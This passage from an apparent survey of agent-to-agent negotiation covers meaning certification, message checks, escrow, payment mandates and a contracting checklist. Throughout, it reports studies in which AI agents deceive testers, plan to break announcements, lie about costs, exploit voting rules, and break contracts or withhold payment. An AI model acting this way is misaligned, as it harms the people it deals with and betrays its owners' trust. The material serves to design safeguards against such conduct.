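The paper describes the last two rows as reductions of 72% and 96%. However, no word passed in 95 of the 100 runs with random meanings. That is the right result for agents with nothing in common, but it means that most of these pairs avoided disagreement because they had no certified words left to use.

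In the first row, even agents with identical meanings lost more than a third of their vocabulary because the test is cautious. By the Wilson formula, a pair that contradicts itself in 2% of cases through random error needs about 150 comparisons to pass at a 5% threshold, and the simulation tested each word on only some of the 400 cases.

In a series of simulations, one agent was made to use words differently partway through, and disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting brought disagreement back to about 2% but cut the average certified vocabulary from 4.4 words to 3.5. Renegotiation raised the vocabulary to 4.0 words.

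A test with language models used two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained to moderate online content by different standards. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed at a 6% threshold. The four that failed were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which a moderator could hardly do without. Restricting the agents to the two certified terms reduced disagreement on 50 new cases from 5.3% to 2.6%. With two terms and 50 cases there were at most 100 comparisons, so the lower figure represents one or two disagreements. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on language models, but it provides little evidence of how much the procedure helps. The agents also had nothing to gain by misusing a word.

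### Certifying agreement in a group

Agents may also give the same answer for different reasons. One might call a delivery on time because the van arrived before noon, and the other because the kitchen signed for it before noon. They would disagree about a delivery that arrived before noon but was signed for after noon.

In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried to certify reasons as well as answers. In their protocol, each agent in a group submits a verdict, the evidence for it and a short explanation. Honest agents rarely write identical explanations, so the protocol uses an embedding model to turn each one into a list of numbers, with similar meanings producing similar lists. It then calculates a central point for the group and rounds it, and the agents sign a hash of the result together with the verdict.

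The main tests used ten agents, two of them malicious. At least five agents had to sign any result, so at least three signers were honest. A round could end in three ways:

- *Semantic commit*: at least five agents give the same verdict for sufficiently similar reasons, and the signed record covers both.
- *Verdict commit*: at least five agents give the same verdict and it has more support than any other, but their reasons differ too much. The record covers only the verdict.
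- *Abort*: the group certifies nothing and records why.

Two negotiators can't get the same protection, because a group needs at least four members to tolerate a dishonest one. The protocol would suit a panel of agents that rules on disputed deliveries. But a pair could still borrow the protocol's distinction between "same answer, same reason" and "same answer only", and treat the second as a warning.

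### What the group tests could decide

The agents ran mostly on GPT-4o mini, an old model, and judged claims about climate change. Xu and colleagues found that checking the reasons added no protection for the verdict itself, and proved why. With two malicious agents, a verdict is certain to be the honest agents' most common answer if it leads by at least three votes. The protocol needs seven agents with matching reasons to give a similar guarantee. At most three agents can then support another verdict, so the lead is at least four, and a simple signed vote would also have accepted the verdict. When the researchers required these guarantees on 50 tasks, the two methods accepted verdicts on the same tasks.

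Groups with more similar reasons weren't more likely to reach the honest agents' verdict. The size of the lead in votes was a better predictor of whether a group would reach it.

The researchers also found a flaw in their own protocol. In one task, the honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence". The two malicious agents sided with the three who had answered "support", tying the vote at five each. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", and five agents were enough to sign, so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict. Requiring a lead of at least one vote for every commit fixed the flaw and lowered the share of tasks that ended in a commit only from 90% to 88%.

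The check on reasons missed most of the attacks it was meant to catch, in which an agent gave the honest verdict and cited real evidence but stretched the conclusion or substituted a faulty argument. When Xu and colleagues set the check to wrongly flag 5% of honest proposals, it caught at most 8% of any type of attack. Comparing the words in each proposal with those that most other agents used caught 38% to 80%. However, this comparison can't distinguish "the supplier pays the restaurant" from "the restaurant pays the supplier", and the researchers didn't test attackers who copied the honest agents' vocabulary while reversing the meaning.

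The embedding check failed because honest agents' explanations differed from one another about as much as they differed from the attacks. At least for the attackers they tested, Xu and colleagues' word-count results contradict their conclusion that no filter can work on free-text explanations.

Restricting the format helped more. When agents had to answer in six words or fewer, the typical distance of an honest answer from the centre of the group fell from 0.430 to 0.020, while the attacks stayed at about 0.7. Honest answers were so alike that an ordinary text comparison would have been enough to tell them from the attacks. This favours tests in which agents answer yes or no about specific cases, as in Schoenegger and colleagues' method, over tests in which they explain what a word means to them.

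The signed record was a little more useful for checking later claims about what the group had decided. Corrupted accounts looked more suspicious than faithful ones 77% of the time when their reasoning had been substituted, but only 62% of the time when the scope of a conclusion had been changed. Guessing would give 50%. The low rate for scope changes is a serious weakness for contracts, where a dispute can easily depend on the difference between "every delivery" and "most deliveries".

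### A partner that gains from ambiguity

A self-interested agent may answer honestly in the test and use the word differently after the deal. Schoenegger and colleagues assume that agents answer honestly. They argue that a deceptive agent would have to recognise the test, plan ahead, keep up a consistent deception and switch later. They think this is likely beyond current systems.

That isn't a safe assumption for today's agents. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, agents already wrote private plans to break their public announcements. The supplier's agent can cheat more easily by answering every test case in the ordinary way, then insisting on another reading when a profitable case comes up. Even if the model doesn't scheme, the supplier can produce the same behavior by changing the agent's instructions after the test. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest unannounced tests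 and hidden test cases as future safeguards, but they didn't try them.

The ledger offers some protection. If the supplier's agent answered "no" to a recorded case in which the food arrived at 12:10, the supplier will find it hard to argue that 12:10 is on time. But the ledger can't enforce the contract, and it doesn't directly cover a delivery unlike any in the test.

An agent can also avoid hard questions by answering "neutral". Schoenegger and colleagues don't count it as a contradiction when one agent gives a definite answer and the other is neutral. They require a minimum share of cases with two definite answers, but set it at only 10% in the simulations. If the restaurant's agent answered 3,000 cases and the supplier's agent was neutral on 2,700 of them, the term could still pass based on the remaining 300. A stricter tester could count these mismatches as disagreements, or require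 definite answers on a list of difficult cases.

Even an accurate test can lose its value if one side controls which cases arise later. Suppose the agents disagree about half of all part-deliveries, which make up 2% of deliveries at the time of the test. They therefore disagree about 1% of deliveries overall, which is low enough to pass at a 5% threshold with a large enough sample. After signing, the supplier finds it cheaper to split orders, and part-deliveries rise to 40%. The agents now disagree about 20% of deliveries, although neither has changed its definition. Retesting on recent deliveries would reveal this, but only after the disputes had begun.

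If one agent can read the other's answers in the ledger before giving its own, it can copy them and pass the test without sharing the meaning. The testers can prevent this by collecting both sets of answers before publishing either.

### Bargaining over the definition

An agent may also push for the definition that benefits it most. Schoenegger and colleagues' method for restoring a dropped term makes this easy, because the agent with more definite answers sets the meaning. A supplier that knows this rule can have its agent answer every case definitely and in the supplier's favour, and the restaurant's agent then has to adopt that usage.

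*Truthful Mechanisms for Multi Agent Self-Interested Correspondence Selection*, by Zhi, Payne and colleagues, analyses a similar problem. Two agents have to match the terms in their vocabularies, and each privately values some matches more than others. For example, one agent's "writer" could match the other's "editor" or "author". An agent that earns more from questions about authors may exaggerate the value of matching "writer" with "author". The researchers look for payment rules under which each agent does best by reporting its values truthfully.

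One such rule charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the other. Suppose the restaurant would gain $30 if "on time" meant the food had reached the kitchen, and the supplier would gain $10 if it meant the van had left the depot. The rule picks the restaurant's definition and charges the restaurant $10. If the supplier claimed its own definition was worth $35, it would get that definition but pay $30 for a gain of $10.

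The money has to go to a third party, because if the supplier received the restaurant's payment, it could claim a value of $29 and collect $29. The method also has to find the best overall set of matches, which takes a lot of computation for very large vocabularies. Zhi and colleagues prove that a mechanism that gives agents no reason to lie but doesn't find the best set can lose at least half of the possible value. They also study a faster method that repeatedly picks the match with the highest combined bid and charges each agent what it bid. Agents may gain by lying, but any stable outcome in which neither agent randomises its bids still achieves at least a quarter of the best total value.

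These payments give agents a reason to report honestly what a definition is worth to them, but no reason to keep using the agreed definition afterwards. If a contract has only a few disputed terms, the agents can include the definitions in the bargain. The restaurant could offer to pay $20 more if "on time" means the food reaches the kitchen by noon. Both sides would gain $10 compared with using the supplier's definition at the original price, and the agreed definition would be part of the offer the supplier accepts.

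## Checking offers and making agreements hold

Agents that have settled what their words mean can still send an invalid offer, accept a deal that loses money, or fail to do what they agreed. Their owners can catch some of these failures with ordinary software that checks messages before they take effect, and can limit the damage from other failures by structuring how the two sides sign and carry out the deal.

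### A checking layer between the agents

Albayaydh and Zhao designed a layer that sits between two agents on A2A and inspects each message before delivering it. In their bargaining schema, an agent can make an offer, accept one, or reject the last offer and leave. The layer handles each message as follows:

1. It checks the message against the schema and the rules of the negotiation. For example, an acceptance must name the offer it accepts, and nobody can move the deadline.
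2. If the message breaks a rule, the layer returns it to the sender with an error notice, and the other agent never receives it.
3. If the message is valid but looks like a mistake, the layer delivers it with a flag. One trigger is an offer that is worse for the sender than its own previous offer, because the sender may have conceded by accident.
4. It records every message and decision.

The researchers tested the layer on the two-good problem described earlier. They used two small models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, each bargaining with a copy of itself, and ran 30 negotiations per model in each condition.

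| | Free text | Structured offers | Structured offers with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements, Llama 3.1 | 90% (97% after an audit) | 100% | 100% |
| Agreements, Llama 4 Scout | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Average efficiency of agreements, Llama 3.1 | 0.753 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| Average efficiency of agreements, Llama 4 Scout | 0.761 | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| Standard deviation of efficiency, Llama 3.1 | 0.102 | 0.152 | 0.083 |
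| Standard deviation of efficiency, Llama 4 Scout | 0.093 | 0.066 | 0.058 |

The improvement in agreement is small. Two of Llama 3.1's three recorded failures with free text had in fact ended in agreement. The program that read the transcripts missed them because it looked for the word "ACCEPT" on a line of its own. In the third, an agent wrote "ACCEPT" under its own counterproposal, a mistake that becomes impossible if an acceptance has to name the other side's offer. Albayaydh and Zhao did not audit Llama 4 Scout's two failures, so structured offers may have prevented only one or two failures in 30 negotiations.

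An even split of both goods scores 0.75 in the basic version of the problem, so agents using free text did little better than that. Llama 4 Scout improved with structured offers, but the checks did not raise its average further. Llama 3.1's average rose slightly with the checks, but with 30 trials a rise that small could easily be chance.

Albayaydh and Zhao see more consistent results as the main benefit of checking offers. For Llama 3.1, the checks nearly halved the standard deviation, but much of the variation they removed had appeared only when the agents switched to structured offers. The change for Llama 4 Scout is too small to mean much.

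### A rule that would forbid haggling

Each offer lists the share of each good that the sender wants. Under one of the layer's rules, the two agents' latest claims to a good can't add up to more than 100%. If the software applied this rule as written, it would block ordinary bargaining.

Suppose agent 1 opens by asking for 80% of A and 40% of B, and agent 2 wants to reply by asking for 40% of A and 80% of B. Their claims add up to 120% of each good, so the layer would have to return the counteroffer. Agent 2 could ask for at most 20% of A and 60% of B, which is what agent 1 has offered it, so it could only accept or ask for less.

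Albayaydh and Zhao planned to measure how often the layer intervened but don't report the result, so it is unclear whether the version they tested enforced this rule literally. A better rule would require each offer, taken alone, to assign exactly 100% of each good. The software should compare the two sides' claims only when they submit their final orders, since a conflict at that point means someone has misread or broken the deal.

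The flag for worsening offers has a similar flaw, because every concession is worse for the agent that makes it. The layer may also need to know the sender's private values to apply the flag. If an agent gives up some of A in return for more of B, only someone who knows how much it values each good can tell whether the new offer is worse for it. A flag that the recipient can see would then reveal something about those values. An owner can avoid this by running the check on its own agent's messages before they are sent.

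### Blocking deals that lose money

The most useful check is whether a deal is better than no deal, and owners should run this check on their own side too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* measures how often agents need it. In the study, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations.

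In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself and was told to reject any deal that would lose it money. The oldest models still agreed to deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the flagships. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which don't reason before they answer, made most of these deals.

In 109 of 138 loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. For example, suppose a buyer with average demand of 40 units agrees to pay $2,700 for 60 units, which it resells at $60 each. If it assumes it will sell them all, it expects revenue of $3,600 and a profit of $900. But it will sell only about 40, for about $2,400, so it should expect to lose about $300. A short program can do this calculation and block the buyer from accepting such a deal.

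A profit check can also catch some misread prices. In four deals, GPT-4o mini put the price per unit in the field for the total payment. A format check would accept this because the field contains a valid number. But if the contract appears to sell 80 units for $45 in total, the seller's profit check will show a loss of $2,355.

In the study's main experiment, agents could write to each other alongside their formal offers. When they could exchange only numbers, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and efficiency from 95.4% to 92.8%, while GPT-5 mini's share of the gains as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Together with Albayaydh and Zhao's results, this supports using structured offers for the terms and keeping free text for explanations and questions.

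Newer models also need a check against loss-making deals. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on bargaining over a single item, trading several resources, and an auction with three buyers and three sellers. In the single-item game, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 270 negotiations with a copy of itself. A safeguard blocked all 13. In 11 of them, the model had written in its reasoning that it should reject the offer. One buyer valued the item at $41.40 and tried to accept a price of $55, even though it had correctly calculated that it would lose $13.60. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have made such errors more common.

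A check can block a bad deal and still leave both sides without a good one. In that example, the seller's cost was $35, so any price between $35 and $41.40 would have benefited both sides, but they reached no deal because the buyer had used the last permitted message. If the check blocks an acceptance earlier in the negotiation, it should return the message so that the agent can make another offer.

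The check can't detect lies about private values either. In another negotiation, a Sonnet seller with a cost of $22.40 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that $25 was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that $25 would be profitable. The seller later refused $26, and the two failed to make a deal that would have benefited both.

### How much the agents should know

Erdogan and colleagues mainly studied how much agents should know about each other. They compared agents that knew the other side's exact values with agents that had only rough information, such as which resource the other side preferred.

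| Result | Rough information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from trading resources, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Gains from trading resources, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Gains in the auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Agreements over a single item, GPT-5.1, four messages | 70.0% | 93.3% |

Exact values helped Sonnet find better trades, but they also let agents see how much more they could demand. In the auctions, buyers from most models bid less and sellers from all models asked for more, until trades that would have benefited both sides no longer went through. GPT-5.1 reached agreement more often in the single-item game but divided the gains much less evenly. Builders therefore need to test how disclosure affects their own agents.

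It also matters who receives the information. In a separate test of four models, agents that negotiated directly did better with rough information. But when a third copy of the model proposed trades to maximise their total, it did best with exact values. A neutral mediator could therefore use information that would be harmful if a rival had it, provided both sides trust the mediator.

### Commit-and-reveal

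Two agents without a mediator can at least ensure that neither changes its answer after seeing the other's. In *commit-and-reveal*, each agent combines its answer with a long random number and sends the hash of the result. Once both hashes have arrived, each agent sends its answer and random number. The other agent recomputes the hash and checks that it matches.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the only possible answers were "A" and "B", an agent could hash both and see which one its partner had sent.

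Albayaydh and Zhao include this procedure in their schema for sealed-bid auctions to stop bidders from changing their bids late. Agents could also use it in the vocabulary tests from the previous section, to stop an agent from seeing its partner's answers first and copying them.

Commit-and-reveal doesn't ensure that an answer is true. An agent can also refuse to reveal its answer after seeing its partner's, so the rules need a penalty for that. Even when honesty is an agent's best strategy, the agent may not choose it. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction experiment, the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so no bidder could gain by misstating its value. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 did so only once.

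### Conditional commitments and disclosure

An agent may be willing to tell the truth but fear how the other side will use it. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries disputing territory. One could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could attack. The first country may therefore refuse inspections, and the two may go to war even though a settlement would have been better for both.

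Di Giovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional on the other side's commitments. In a price negotiation, a buyer's program might prove its highest price only if the seller's program will prove its lowest price and is committed to trading halfway between the two. If those prices are $90 and $60, they trade at $75. If the seller's program has no such commitment, the buyer's program reveals nothing, so the seller can't learn that the buyer would pay $90 and then demand $89.

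"Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure" proves that agents that can make disclosing private information conditional on each other's commitments can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect if the others tried to hold its payoff down. This includes efficient outcomes that ordinary bargaining with private information may not reach. The proof assumes that agents can verify private information, condition their choices on each other's commitments, and share a trusted source of randomness. Current systems don't have these abilities. A company's highest acceptable price would be especially hard to prove, because it depends on what the company would do if the talks failed.

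This approach can also bring back the problem of unshared conventions. The simplest program of this kind cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own, so two programs that express the same policy in different code would not cooperate. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe programs that tolerate more differences in code, building on a 2019 method by Caspar Oesterheld.

### Reading the terms back

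Before accepting an offer, an agent can restate the terms in a different form and ask the other side to confirm them. Suppose the supplier offers the restaurant ten cases for $600. The restaurant's agent could reply, "You will deliver 120 bottles by noon on Friday, and we will pay $5 a bottle." A supplier that meant 60 bottles at $10 each would see that both the quantity and the price per bottle were wrong. Repeating "ten cases for $600" would not reveal the misunderstanding, because both agents would agree to those words.

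Reading back prevents misunderstandings about any term the agent restates. It doesn't help if the partner knowingly confirms a wrong reading, or if neither side thinks to raise a question, such as whether the supplier may deliver in two parts.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested something close to this. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares. Each has chips of only one of these colours, so it may need its partner to pay for some of its moves. Before they start, they can agree on which squares each will pay for. The researchers compared two ways of recording the agreement:

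- A separate model turned the conversation into a list of squares and payers. Both agents had to accept the list, and software then made the payments.
- The agents had no list. The separate model reread the whole conversation at every move and decided whether the agreement covered it.

On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the list and 61% without any contract. When the agreement existed only in the conversation, both reached it in 46% of games, a worse result than with no contract.

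Both kinds of agreement covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish, so the agents still had to trade along the way. Agents that had only the conversation more often assumed the agreement was enough and made fewer trades, which mattered more than misreading. The result supports putting the terms in a written list that both sides accept. It doesn't show how many misunderstandings a read-back prevents, and the models were mostly older ones paired with copies of themselves.

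### One signed record

Once both agents have confirmed the terms, they should sign the same text. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a system in which software computes a hash of the signed agreement, and every later step, including payments, evidence of delivery and claims, has to quote that hash. This prevents confusion over which of several proposals was final. Agents can also reread the signed text before they act, which could prevent some of the abandoned agreements that Yao and colleagues observed. However, the agents can still disagree about what "a case" means, and a signature doesn't show that the signer can deliver.

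*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things they have no means of doing. A supplier's agent might promise delivery on Friday without access to the system that books the vans. Before the agent signs, its owner should check that it has the necessary tools, stock and authority.

The record also has to specify who can change it. In the simulated workplace chats of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it, while larger models dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models resumed a cancelled promise when a bystander told them to. A restaurant's order should therefore name the people or agents who may cancel it, and the record should include every change they make.

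### Why a signature is not enough

Defining messages as commitments, as Singh proposed, makes it possible to identify a breach but doesn't prevent one. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading models broke public promises in an average of 56.6% of scenarios, usually without any sign in their reasoning that they knew it.

Agents can break an agreement even when it is a formal contract. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 11-week catering contracts, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. Each model faced a program that kept the contract for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often. As the customer, it typically withheld the final payment after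 all the food had arrived.

The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty wasn't the main reason for the breaches. They had been instructed to maximise their own payoff, and the worst consequence of a breach was that the partner stopped cooperating. When the researchers told them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned less. An owner can add such instructions to its own agent's prompt but can't make the other agent's owner do the same.

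None of the 159 agreements that the models negotiated themselves included a clause on what to do if something went wrong, such as a missed delivery, even though prices varied and ingredients could spoil. The models added such clauses when prompted, but this did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep.

In principle, software can enforce the terms directly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gate that executes an agent's action only with a proof that the action complies with a formal contract. Two companies could sign the same contract and let a third party that both trust run the gate. This would stop even a malicious agent from taking a forbidden action through the gate. But the paper develops the design only for one agent under one contract, and it acknowledges that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms.

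### Escrow

With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. The buyer can't take the goods and then withhold the final payment, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, because the money has already left its account. Escrow is also safer for the buyer than paying the seller in advance.

Someone still has to decide whether the seller has delivered. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes systems that release the money when both parties confirm completion, and others in which a separate agent inspects the work. In the first kind, a dishonest buyer can hold up the payment by refusing to confirm. An inspecting agent avoids this, but the seller might bribe or secretly control it.

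Software can settle simple cases. For example, a program could release $600 after counting ten scanned barcodes. According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), such programs can't judge complex work and need an outside judge, which could be an AI. They would also need a judge to decide whether a case of six bottles satisfies an order for "a case". The parties should therefore agree on what evidence the judge will accept before they pay.

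### Signed purchase mandates

Payment protocols deal with a different risk, that an agent spends its owner's money without proper permission. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, uses signed permissions called mandates. In 2026, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, and released version 0.2, which lets agents pay while their users are absent. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how such a payment works:

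1. The user signs *open mandates* that set limits on the purchase and the payment, for example "up to $600 for 120 bottles". Each also names the cryptographic key of the agent that may use it.
2. The agent puts together an order with the merchant, and the merchant signs it.
3. The agent signs two *closed mandates*, one for the order and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed order.
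4. The merchant and the payment provider check the signatures, the hash and the user's limits before any money moves.
5. The merchant and the payment processor issue receipts, which the parties can use with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

These steps prevent anyone from changing the order after the agent signs it or using the permission to pay for a different order. They also stop the agent from exceeding the limits the user signed, provided the merchant and the payment provider do their checks.

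Signed mandates don't protect the conversation that produced the order. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats, including false information that leads an agent to sign a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. They demonstrated attacks covering the eight most serious threats on a test system. An honest misunderstanding can have the same result. If the merchant's order lists "10 cases" and the user's limit mentions only $600, every signature and check can be correct even though the restaurant receives 60 bottles instead of the 120 it wanted.

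### When the parties meant different things

Courts have faced this problem too. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case from 1864, a seller agreed to supply cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller sent the cotton on the December ship, and the buyers refused it, saying they had meant the October one. The court ruled for the buyers without giving reasons. Lawyers usually cite the case for the principle that there is no contract if the parties attach different meanings to an essential term and neither meaning is more reasonable.

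Courts more often find that one meaning should prevail. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, one party's meaning prevails if the other knew or had reason to know it, and the first had no reason to know the other's meaning. A read-back can therefore have legal value. If the restaurant's agent wrote "120 bottles" and the supplier's agent accepted without objecting, the restaurant could argue that the supplier had reason to know what it meant, though winning in court months later would be too late for Friday's delivery.

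### A checklist from first offer to performance

1. Agree on which messages are binding, when offers expire and what happens if there is no deal.
2. Put the terms in structured offers that name each party and use basic units, such as bottles instead of cases. Use free text for questions and explanations.
3. Check each offer separately for missing fields, wrong totals and passed deadlines. Return invalid offers with a reason.
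4. Decide what your agent may reveal, and test whether revealing it improves the results.
5. Before your agent accepts, have a separate program calculate what the deal is worth to you. Block the acceptance if the deal is worse than no deal, and let the agent try again if there is time.
6. Read the terms back in different words and units, and wait for an explicit confirmation.
7. Confirm that your agent has the means and authority to do what it promises. Add terms for late, partial or missing deliveries.
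8. Have both sides sign the same record, including who may change or cancel it.
9. Put the payment in escrow, or divide it so that neither side has much to gain by stopping early. Name the judge and the evidence that will count.
10. Have your agent reread the signed record before every order, delivery or payment, and block any action that doesn't match it.
11. Count what arrives, keep the receipts, and resolve any difference before placing the next order.
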